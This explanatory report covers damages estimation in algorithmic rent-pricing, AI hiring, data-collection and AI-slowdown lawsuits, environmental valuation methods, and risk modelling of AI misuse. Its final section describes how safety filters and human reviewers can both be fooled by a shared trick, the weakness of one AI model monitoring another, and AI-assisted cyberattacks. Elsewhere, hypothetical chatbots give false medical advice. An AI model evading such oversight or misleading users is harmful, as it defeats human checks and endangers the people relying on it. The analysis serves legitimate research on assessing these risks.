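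The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, gave a much larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated that coordination cost tenants $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, and a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. It assumed that rents already reflected coordination instead of testing for it, and cited an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so the two estimates are not independent.

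| | Calder-Wang and Kim, products separate | Calder-Wang and Kim, all customers coordinating | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Extra rent per month | $24.90 | $53.10 | $70 |
| Share of average rent | about 1.7% | about 3.7% | 4% |
| Yearly total | $1.26 billion | $2.68 billion | $3.8 billion |

#### Why the estimates differ

Higher rents in 2023 explain part of the gap. Most of the rest comes from how each model treats the choices open to tenants.

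Both models use elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the rent rises by 1%. A landlord maximising profit sets the rent so that the share of it above cost equals one divided by the elasticity. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses elasticities of 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together, ignoring the minus signs. For landlords using the same software, it uses a value on a straight line between the two, based on their share of the market.

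In a city where a quarter of apartments use the same software, the group's elasticity is 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.08. If one of those apartments rents for $1,750, its cost is $1,750 × (1 − 1/4.08), or about $1,321. A landlord with that cost who competed alone would charge $1,321 / (1 − 1/4.79), or about $1,669, so the overcharge is about $81.

Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 paper gives lower elasticities, 3.26 and 1.30. Using these in the Council's method raises the estimated overcharge to about $137. The newer inputs therefore widen the gap between the two estimates, so another part of the method must explain it.

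The straight line is probably the cause. A landlord gains from a partner's high rent only if some of the tenants that rent drives away move into the landlord's own building. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, 79% of the tenants who leave a building in the data move to housing that isn't in the data. If a quarter of the other 21% choose a building that uses the same software, only about one departing tenant in twenty goes to a partner. Coordination is then worth much less than the Council's method implies. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose work PYMNTS describes, add that apartment buildings are usually nearly full and have little room for a partner's former tenants.

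Both teams think their totals are too low because the totals leave out rent increases by landlords who didn't use the software. But the Council concedes that none of the cost is due to the software if landlords would have coordinated without it. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, raise the further possibility that pooling information can change rents even when nobody colludes. Whether that change counts as damage depends on whether the court considers the pooling itself unlawful, which can't be determined from rent data.

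### What the RealPage cases have produced

No court has had to choose between these estimates, because the main cases have ended in settlements. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.925 million, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. They cover people who rented apartments in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. The case continues against other defendants, according to Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*.

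If Calder-Wang and Kim's lower figure applied throughout those seven years, the overcharge would be almost $9 billion, and the settlements would return about 4% of it before legal fees, or little more than 1% on the Council's figure. The estimates cover every landlord using the software and the settlements only some, so neither percentage shows that the tenants settled for too little. The tenants might also have lost. The judge had refused to treat the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, which is automatically illegal. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), he pointed out that landlords had joined at different times and had not completely handed the decision over to the algorithm. The tenants would therefore have had to prove that the arrangement harmed competition, so they might have needed an estimate of the but-for world to establish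 liability as well as damages.

Public enforcers have mostly obtained changes in conduct and modest payments. The US Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage requires the company to stop using competitors' private data in its rent recommendations and to remove features that limit price cuts. Ten states that had joined the lawsuit were not part of that settlement. Greystar, the largest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million to tenants and $7 million to nine states, according to Fortune (2025). Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports that the District of Columbia obtained $9.3 million from two other landlords.

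In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that five attorneys general could still seek civil fines and injunctions but not damages for their residents, because the tenants' settlements already covered those losses. Law360 summarises the ruling in *IN RE*, its timeline of the case.

### Comparing a hiring system with a fairer one

A rejected job applicant has no market price to compare with, but an expert can compare the employer's software with a less discriminatory alternative, a system that predicts job performance equally well but rejects fewer people from the disadvantaged group. To find one, engineers train many versions on the same data, vary the information each one uses, and hold the number of interviews constant. They look for the sufficiently accurate version with the smallest gap in rejection rates between groups.

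Suppose 5,000 older and 5,000 younger applicants compete for 1,000 interviews. The employer's software selects 350 older applicants, and the best alternative would have selected 450, so older applicants lose 100 interviews because of the software. If one interview in five leads to a job, they lose 20 jobs, or $1 million at $50,000 in lost pay per job.

If the court instead assumed that a fair system would select equal numbers from both groups, older applicants would have lost 150 interviews, and the total would be $1.5 million. That baseline is simpler, but it assumes the two groups are equally qualified. The first baseline depends on how hard the engineers searched and how much accuracy they were willing to give up. Neither baseline identifies the people who would have got the jobs.

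*Mobley v. Workday* may test such comparisons on a very large scale. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval to a group claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The company denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

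Lin reasoned that the applicants shared one alleged injury because they all had to compete on unequal terms, whether or not each would have got a job. This lets the case proceed without the court reconstructing more than a billion decisions. Her order did not decide whether the software puts older people at a disadvantage, and Workday can ask her to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence. If the applicants win and claim lost wages, the court will still have to estimate how many jobs they would have got.

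A less discriminatory alternative also carries less legal weight in an age case. In a race or sex discrimination case, claimants can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a fairer method was available. The alternative could still help an expert calculate damages.

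### Putting a fee on data in *Gormsen v Meta*

Sometimes the claimant would have been no richer in the but-for world. English courts have long awarded "user damages" in some of these cases. If someone takes a neighbour's horse for a ride without asking and returns it unharmed, the neighbour has lost no money, but the rider owes a reasonable hiring fee.

Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law scholar, wants to apply this idea to personal data. She is suing Meta on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users in the UK. She claims that the company abused its dominance by requiring people to let it collect data about their activity on other websites and apps as a condition of using Facebook. The Competition Appeal Tribunal found her original method of calculating losses inadequate in 2023, but allowed a revised claim to proceed in 2024.

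In July 2026 Meta lost an appeal that would have prevented the users from seeking user damages, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*. The UK Supreme Court had rejected such damages in a data protection case against Google in 2021, but the new ruling lets Gormsen seek them under competition law. She still has to prove the abuse and what a reasonable fee would have been.

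To set the fee, a court can imagine a negotiation between Meta and its users. If the extra data earns Meta £5 per user a year and a typical user would accept £1, the fee lies between those amounts. For 45 million users, that is £45 million to £225 million a year. The expert no longer has to show what users would have done with the data themselves, but the result depends on how the court divides the gain and whether Facebook, in a competitive market, would have paid for the data or stopped collecting it.

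### Damages for AI products that nobody built

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The complaint relies mainly on public statements. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of AI progress. According to the complaint, Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. The subscribers also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They have not proved any of this, and public support for an idea may not amount to an agreement.

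The subscribers claim they are paying the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced, and they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $24 to her, and without the agreement it would have been worth $26. The overcharge is $2 a month. For ten million subscribers, that comes to $20 million a month, which US antitrust law would triple.

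Both values in this example are hard to estimate, and the second is for a product that does not exist. An expert could extend the trend in the models' test scores from before September 2026, but progress may speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to the alleged agreement. Developers outside the agreement are a poor comparison if they learn from the leading companies, since they would slow down too. Converting test scores into money is just as hard. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in both 2023 and 2025, although the models had improved greatly, so an expert can infer little from its price about what an improvement is worth.

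*Story Parchment* does not solve this problem, because the subscribers must first prove that they lost something, and they concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the products on sale. Their request for an injunction is easier to support, since they must show a threatened loss but need not estimate its amount.

A full account of a slowdown's effects would include any reduction in the chance of a disaster, but an antitrust court probably would not count that benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, holding that competitors cannot defend an agreement under antitrust law by arguing that competition is harmful.

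### Data that would settle the baseline

For rents, the most useful evidence is in the pricing software. Calder-Wang and Kim could not examine the algorithm, so they could not tell how coordinated rents came about. An expert with access could run the algorithm twice on the same day's information, with and without rivals' private data, and compare both recommendations with the leases tenants signed. This would isolate the effect of the private data, as *Comcast* requires. But it would understate the overcharge if the remaining data included market rents that coordination had already raised.

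RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department offers another test. Economists can check whether rents in buildings with the software fell relative to rents in similar buildings that never had it, once the software stopped using competitors' private data. They will have to account for other changes made at about the same time, including new laws on rent-setting software in California and New York.

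Employers learn how well people perform only by hiring them, so they have no performance records for the applicants their software rejected. An alternative system may look less accurate simply because it favours those applicants. Interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants would help, provided the employer also kept each application and the version of the software that scored it.

For data, a change Apple made in 2021 comes close to the right experiment. Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta told investors that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. That figure is worldwide and covers only iPhones and iPads, but Meta's internal records could show how much less it earned from British users who refused.

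In the slowdown case, the best evidence would be the companies' release plans and computing budgets from before September 2026. AI projects often run late even without an agreement to slow down, so an expert would also need to know how often each company had met its earlier plans.

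## Can losses without a market price be valued?

An unpolluted marsh and an evening without distraction have no market price, so economists cannot value their loss by comparing prices before and after the wrongdoing. American environmental law has dealt with this problem since the 1980s. When oil or chemicals damage a river, a beach or a population of wild birds, officials called trustees sue on the public's behalf and must put a figure on the loss. They can estimate the cost of repair, calculate how much new habitat would make up for what the public went without, or ask people what they would have paid to prevent the damage. AI systems and social media can also cause losses that have no market price, and economists have begun to value some of them in similar ways.

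### The cost of repair

In 1986 the US Interior Department wrote rules for claims under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay for contaminated sites. A polluter would owe either the cost of restoring the resource or the value of the use people had lost, whichever was less. If a market price existed, officials had to base the use value on it. The D.C. Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, struck down both rules. The judges gave the example of a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. Under the rules, the polluter would owe only the market price of the pelts, about $15 each, even if restoring the colony cost far more.

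According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, the court held that the "lesser of" rule violated Congress's intent that polluters pay for repair. The court allowed exceptions where repair was impossible or its cost was grossly out of proportion to the use value. It also told the department to seriously consider non-use value, which is what people would give up to preserve something they never expect to visit.

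The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) brings these claims for coasts and seas. NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995) divides what the polluter owes into three parts: the cost of returning the resource to its baseline (the condition it would have been in without the spill), compensation for what the public lost in the meantime, and the reasonable cost of the assessment. Trustees must spend everything they recover, except the assessment costs, on restoring or replacing natural resources.

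### Habitat equivalency analysis

The loss in the meantime is the hardest part to measure. A marsh that recovers in ten years has still sheltered fewer fish and filtered less water for ten years. Habitat equivalency analysis compensates the public with extra habitat, and sets its size so that the services it provides equal the services lost:

new acres = *A* × Σ [*l*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [*g*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ]

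Here *A* is the number of damaged acres, *l*ₜ is the share of normal services each of them fails to provide in year *t*, and *g*ₜ is the gain from each new acre in that year. The discount rate *r*, usually 3%, gives less weight to later years because people would rather have a healthy marsh now than later.

In NOAA's example, oil covers 20 acres of marsh in 2000 and halves the services the marsh provides. Recovery begins in 2002 and finishes at the end of 2009. The public loses the equivalent of one year of services from 60 acres, or from 55.1 acres after discounting. As compensation, trustees improve a nearby site that starts at 25% of a healthy marsh's services and reaches 100% after ten years. If the improvement is permanent, each acre gains about 21 discounted years of service, so 2.6 acres are enough. If it lasts only 20 years, 7.3 acres are needed. At $100,000 an acre, the polluter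 pays about $260,000 in the first case and $730,000 in the second.

Trustees can set compensation for a damaged marsh without deciding what the marsh is worth. The main alternative to survey methods is habitat equivalency analysis. According to *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis 30 Years*, trustees nearly always use it or a version that counts animals. After a spill that kills ducks, for example, they estimate the "lost duck-years" and pay for enough habitat to replace them.

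But someone has to choose what to count. NOAA's example uses the density of grass shrimp to measure the health of the whole marsh. If the shrimp recovered faster than the fish, the calculation would understate the loss. The method also requires that the replacement services be similar in type, quality and value to those lost, and that the loss be too small to change the value of each unit. NOAA points out that one more salmon is worth much more after a failed harvest than in a year of plenty.

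### The oil-spill surveys

When a loss has no comparable replacement, trustees may use contingent valuation. Interviewers describe the damage and a plan to prevent it from happening again, then ask people whether they would pay for the plan.

The best-known early survey followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989, when a tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Economists working for the state interviewed 1,043 people across the United States in 1991. They described a plan to have ships escort tankers through the area for ten years, and asked each person to vote for or against it at a given one-off tax. The first amount ranged from $10 to $120, and a second question raised or lowered it. The median household would pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion for the country. In a later analysis, the same researchers used the mean, about $79, and got $7.2 billion. Exxon settled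 the governments' civil claims for $900 million before any court had ruled on the survey.

The median is the largest tax that half of households would accept, so it is a natural guide to how a vote would go. But compensation is supposed to cover the total loss, which requires the mean, so a few people who care intensely can more than double the amount owed.

The survey after BP's *Deepwater Horizon* spill in 2010 was larger and more cautious. As Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) explains, such surveys are meant to measure the loss to people who never visit the Gulf of Mexico as well as those who do. Interviewers visited 3,656 adults at home in 2013 and 2014 and described a plan that would prevent another spill with the same effects. Each person heard one tax amount and one of two lists of injuries. The shorter list covered oiled marshes,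 dead birds and lost recreation trips. The longer one added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-off tax | Voted for the plan, shorter list | Voted for the plan, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The researchers used these votes to calculate the minimum that households would pay on average. With the longer list, 28.1% of people voted for a $435 tax, so that share of households was counted as willing to pay exactly $435, even if some would have paid $1,000. The yes vote was 6.5 points higher at $265, so another 6.5% of households were counted at $265. The same method was used for each lower amount, and households that would refuse even $15 were counted as zero. The result was $153 per household, or $17.2 billion for the 113 million households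 the sample represented.

About $122 of the $153 mean comes from people who accepted the highest tax. If half of them were only expressing support for the Gulf and would actually have paid nothing, the total would fall to about $10 billion. Fewer than half of respondents would pay $65, so a total based on the median instead of the mean would be under $7.4 billion. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources. The decisions behind that settlement are confidential, so the survey's influence on it is unknown.

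### Whether answers respond to the size of the harm

Critics doubt that people answering these surveys are putting a price on the damage. They may instead be paying for the feeling of having supported a good cause, in which case they would give much the same answer for a spill ten times as large. In a study that Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. On average, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

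NOAA asked a panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, whether courts could use such surveys. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for assessing damages. It recommended face-to-face interviews, questions framed as a vote on a specific payment, and reminders about other uses for the money. It also said a survey would be unreliable if the answers did not vary adequately with the scale of the damage.

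In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman argued that people overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, that they demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it, and that their answers still don't reflect the size of the harm. Richard Carson, who had led the *Exxon Valdez* survey, replied that most well-designed studies find higher values for larger harms. He also gave a good explanation for the result of the bird survey. Its questionnaire had described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so people may reasonably have thought the difference was small.

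The *Deepwater Horizon* survey met the minimum requirement, since the longer list of injuries raised the value from $136 to $153. Hausman's side wants a stricter test. Suppose a household would pay $136 to prevent the injuries on the shorter list, and then another $50 to protect the dolphins, corals and turtles. It should be willing to pay $186 to prevent all the injuries. But the interviewers didn't ask anyone to value the extra injuries separately, so the survey can't show whether $17 is the right difference. The answers clearly weren't random, but that is a weak basis for choosing between a total of $17 billion and half that amount.

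### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a social media app, and treat the answer as their benefit from it. These surveys usually find that people value social media highly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this method can count a loss as a gain.

The researchers asked American college students what payment they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. They then asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, if everyone left together. Some students faced a chance of having to carry out their choices, so the answers were less hypothetical than those in the oil-spill surveys. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a Becker Friedman Institute brief on an earlier version of the study,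 gives these averages.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The $59 is the value of using TikTok compared with being the only one who doesn't. Part of that value comes from not missing jokes, plans and gossip, a loss that exists only because everyone else is there. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off. The loss from being left out must therefore be about $87, which is enough to keep students on an app they would rather nobody had. Ordinary measures of consumer benefit take other people's use as given, so they count avoiding exclusion as a benefit and ignore the loss to people who never joined.

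The choice of question would determine whether a damages estimate shows a benefit or a loss. If 100,000 students gave the same answers all year, the figure for one student leaving while the others stay would imply a benefit of about $77 million a year, and the figure for everyone leaving would imply a loss of about $36 million. A company's expert could cite the first figure and a state's expert could cite the second, though both come from the same experiment.

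The finding also bears on the Federal Trade Commission's test for an unfair practice, which requires an injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. A student who deletes TikTok alone avoids one loss but suffers a larger one, which counts against a company's argument that anyone can delete an app.

A court should not use these dollar amounts directly in its calculation. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* stresses that the participants were college students, and younger teenagers may feel differently. Four weeks without an app may also feel different from a permanent change. The results, like Zachary Ward's figures for New Mexico, also describe a world without the app, whereas a court would need to imagine a world with a lawful version of it.

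### Dividing a shared harm by emissions

When many companies contribute to one environmental loss, someone also has to divide the bill. Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that would make large fossil fuel companies pay for adapting to climate change, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Vermont's law tells the state treasurer to calculate what emissions have cost the state. New York's legislators fixed the total themselves, at $75 billion over 25 years. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026), the law covers companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024, and each would pay a proportional share:

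payment = $75 billion × company's emissions / emissions of all the companies covered

If a company produced 5 billion of the 100 billion tons that all these companies emitted, it would owe $3.75 billion.

Dividing climate damage among companies is fairly easy because every ton of emissions does the same damage, but measuring the damage is much harder. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin attempted this in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025). They simulated the climate with and without one company's emissions, translated the difference into extra heat on the hottest days in each region, and used past data to estimate how much that heat had slowed economic growth. They attributed $28 trillion of losses between 1991 and 2020 to 111 large producers. For Chevron alone, their estimate ranged from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

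Oil companies can object that rivals would have sold the fuel if they had not, much as Meta could say that teenagers would have moved to TikTok. They can also point out that motorists burned most of the fuel and benefited from it. The simulation doesn't resolve these objections, which are partly about who ought to pay. But it shows that a court could trace a small share of a global harm to one company, if the court accepts a wide margin of error.

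So far the courts have stopped New York on other grounds. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, ruled that the state's law would in effect regulate emissions worldwide, which conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act and intrudes on foreign affairs. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that state officials had only just begun to work out who owed what. A second federal judge blocked the law in September, and New York is appealing both rulings. Two challenges to Vermont's law were argued in March, and both were still undecided after the Sannes ruling, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*.

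The US Supreme Court may settle part of the question first. On 5 October 2026 it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies over the local costs of climate change. A majority seemed sceptical of Boulder's claim, although some justices also doubted the companies' broadest constitutional arguments (Roll Call, 2026, *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court*). More than two dozen similar lawsuits could depend on the result (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). None of these disputes depends on whether emissions are a fair basis for dividing the costs.

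Hours of use are a much less reliable unit for dividing up the harm from apps, but the method might work for something more uniform, such as unlawful automated calls.

### Which AI losses fit these methods

Time is the easiest loss to value. Transport economists routinely price an hour of delay, and US officials have valued personal travel time at about half of hourly household income. Suppose a faulty customer-service chatbot wastes ten minutes for each of a million people. At $15 an hour, the loss is $2.5 million. The chatbot's logs would record how long each conversation lasted, though an expert would still have to estimate how long a working system would have taken.

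Attention is harder to value because time spent on a feed can be enjoyable, harmful or both. Experiments like the one with students can measure the net effect, provided researchers ask what people would want if everyone's use changed together. The same approach could work for AI writing tools, which some students may use mainly because their classmates do.

The value people put on privacy depends on whether they are asked what they would pay to keep it or what they would demand to give it up. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that left no record of their purchases, and offered to swap it for a $12 card that recorded them. About half kept the private card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card, and only about one in ten swapped it for the private one. Both groups had the same two options, so a court that wanted a price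 for privacy would first have to decide who owned it at the start. If the law gives people a right to their data, the amount they would demand to give it up is the more natural measure. For oil spills, the NOAA panel recommended the lower measure, what people would pay, because it is more conservative.

Privacy losses can also be only partly repaired. A judge can order a company to delete unlawfully collected data or retrain a model without it, and engineers can estimate what that would cost. But once outsiders have copied the data, it can't be made private again at any price.

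A version of habitat equivalency may be useful for damage to trust in information. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people false medical advice, and a trial shows that one correction removes half of the false belief the advice creates. The company could make up for the lost accuracy by sending each person two equally effective corrections, or by providing an equivalent amount of reliable information elsewhere. NOAA uses the same reasoning when a replacement marsh is half as productive as the original and so has to be twice as large. The method works best for specific errors that researchers can test people on. General distrust of news has many causes and no agreed unit of measurement.

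Elections fit none of these methods well. A thousand false messages may do negligible harm in a landslide but decide a close race, so they cannot be given a fixed value per message. A survey asking voters what they would pay to undo the result would be worse, because supporters of the winning side might offer nothing, and rich voters could offer more than poor ones although each has one vote. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote in December 2024 over an alleged online influence campaign. Officials could add up the cost of holding another vote, but that is mostly spending on staff and polling stations, and would be much the same whether or not the first result was fair. A penalty for breaking election rules is easier to defend than any estimate of loss.

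### Why a court may prefer the repair bill

A judge can check a repair cost, such as a $500,000 line in a budget, against contractors' bids, staff salaries and the cost of similar work elsewhere. Both sides can argue about the wording of a survey, but nobody can check its result against a correct answer. *Legal Obstacles for Contingent* (2017), a book chapter by defence lawyers including one at BP, disputes the idea that courts have accepted these surveys for non-use losses. Defence lawyers have an obvious interest in the question, but judges have had few chances to rely on such figures because the largest cases settled.

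Survey answers may also reflect anger at the company. Someone who votes for a $435 tax after hearing about dead dolphins may partly want to punish whoever killed them. If a court uses that answer to set compensation and then adds a penalty, the company pays twice for the same anger. If compensation is based on repair costs instead, the money funds work the public can inspect, and trustees can let the polluter do that work itself.

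Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that New Mexico generally doesn't allow damages for a public nuisance defined by statute, so the $567 million Meta must pay for abatement had to be based on the cost of treatment and related services. Under NOAA's approach, a claim would also include the years young people had already lost.

That omission is a general weakness of repair bills. When the fix is cheap, as with the pricing algorithm in case A, a company that pays only for the fix keeps most of the benefit. A reasonable compromise is to start with the repair bill and add the cost of replacement services for the loss before the repair is complete. Courts could then use surveys only for losses that no project can replace and as a rough check on whether a repair is worth its price.

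### Testing the surveys against real choices

Economists could settle much of the dispute over surveys by comparing what people say they would do with what they do when the payment is real. Robert Johnston did this in a Rhode Island village in the early 2000s. He asked residents how they would vote on a plan to bring in public water at a stated cost, and their answers closely matched a later binding vote. But those residents knew they would use the water, so votes on protecting a distant place that few voters will see would be a better test of non-use value.

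Settling the dispute over scale requires surveys with more than two levels of harm. Researchers could ask respondents to value several groups of injuries separately, in sequence and together, then check whether the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. Researchers and their critics should agree in advance on how large a discrepancy would count as a failure.

Australia's social media ban has created a real version of the situation students were asked about. Since December 2025, the main platforms have had to keep out children under 16, but some children have got around the ban. If the findings on TikTok and Instagram apply to younger teenagers, those whose friends have all left should need little or no payment to stay off the platforms, while those whose friends are still online should demand much more.

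## Can a risk that has not materialised be given a usable number?

Surveys and repair bills put a price on damage that already exists, and in case C there is none. The system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster. Every calculation so far has assumed that 0.1%, but in practice somebody would have to estimate it with little experience to go on. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance is no higher than 0.1%, a regulator would have to watch the system run for about 3,000 years without a disaster. Watching a hundred similar systems at once would cut this to 30 years, but companies replace AI systems far more often than that.

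### How engineers estimate the chance of a rare disaster

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate risks that have not materialised. They divide a possible disaster into smaller events that happen more often, estimate the chance of each, and combine the results.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an AI system's filter lets through one dangerous request in 100, and a human reviewer misses one in 50 of those. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 5,000 gets past both. But if one in ten of the filter's failures involves a trick that always fools the reviewer too, about one in 850 does. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.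 They are a particular worry when a developer uses one AI model to check another like it, since both may have the same weakness.

Near misses provide more data than disasters. Since 1979 the US nuclear regulator has studied faults at power plants and estimated how close each came to damaging a reactor core. If plants had 20 such faults in a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown, the expected number of meltdowns for that year would be 0.02, even if none happened.

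When data are too scarce to estimate a risk, analysts use a structured process to collect estimates from experts. Each expert privately gives an estimate and a range, reads the others' reasons, and then revises. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the nuclear regulator's use of such panels as a precedent for AI, which has few past disasters to learn from.

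The record of these methods is mixed. The first major study of American reactors, published in 1975, was better at identifying sources of danger than at estimating how large the danger was. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated its own uncertainty. But it had identified small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved both.

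### A small event tree for AI misuse

Suppose the disaster in case C is an attack on a country's payment network by criminals who use the AI system for help. Four steps have to happen in the same year. Each percentage below assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The system's safeguards fail to stop them | 5% | 10% | 20% |
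| The attack gets into the network | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The network's defenders fail to contain it | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Disaster (all four multiplied) | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The high figure for each step is four times the low one, so the high and low totals differ by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. Expected harm ranges from about $310,000 to $80 million a year.

If the errors in the four steps are independent, the true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, then the total has roughly a 90% chance of lying between 0.025% and 0.4%. Analysts usually calculate this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step many thousands of times. But an expert who overrates criminals' skill will probably set several steps too high, and the range for the total is then much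 wider.

Suppose a panel of experts works through a tree like this, and their estimates of the yearly chance range from 0.01% to 1%. The table applies these estimates to case C, including the redesign that would halve the risk at a cost of $1 million a year.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Harm the redesign prevents per year | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
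| 0.01% | $500,000 | $250,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $2.5 million | 99.0% |
| 1% | $50 million | $25 million | 90.4% |

A single figure then depends on the method used to combine the estimates. If three experts give the three values in the table, the ordinary average is 0.37%, and expected harm is $18.5 million a year. The most pessimistic expert's estimate accounts for 90% of that. The ordinary average is correct if each expert is equally likely to be right, but a company that had to pay would have good reason to ask who chose the experts.

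### The 2025 models of AI risk

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. For each kind of attack, they multiplied four numbers:

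expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of these by half, the expected loss would be about five times as large.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues used a standard list of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They chose this over a detailed tree for one typical computer network because data on particular networks are sparse and experts would have had too many numbers to estimate. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack needs ten steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 80% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 11% to 35%.

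The researchers first used crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate losses in a world where AI gave attackers almost no help. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve particular problems in two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. This links the estimates to test results that anyone can measure, though neither test covers skills such as tricking an employee into giving up a password.

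Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine models, the one of ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

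In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the other two, which covered ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those the researchers had used for the world without AI, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that pull an average up. The apparent benefit of AI in these two models may therefore come largely from the narrower ranges.

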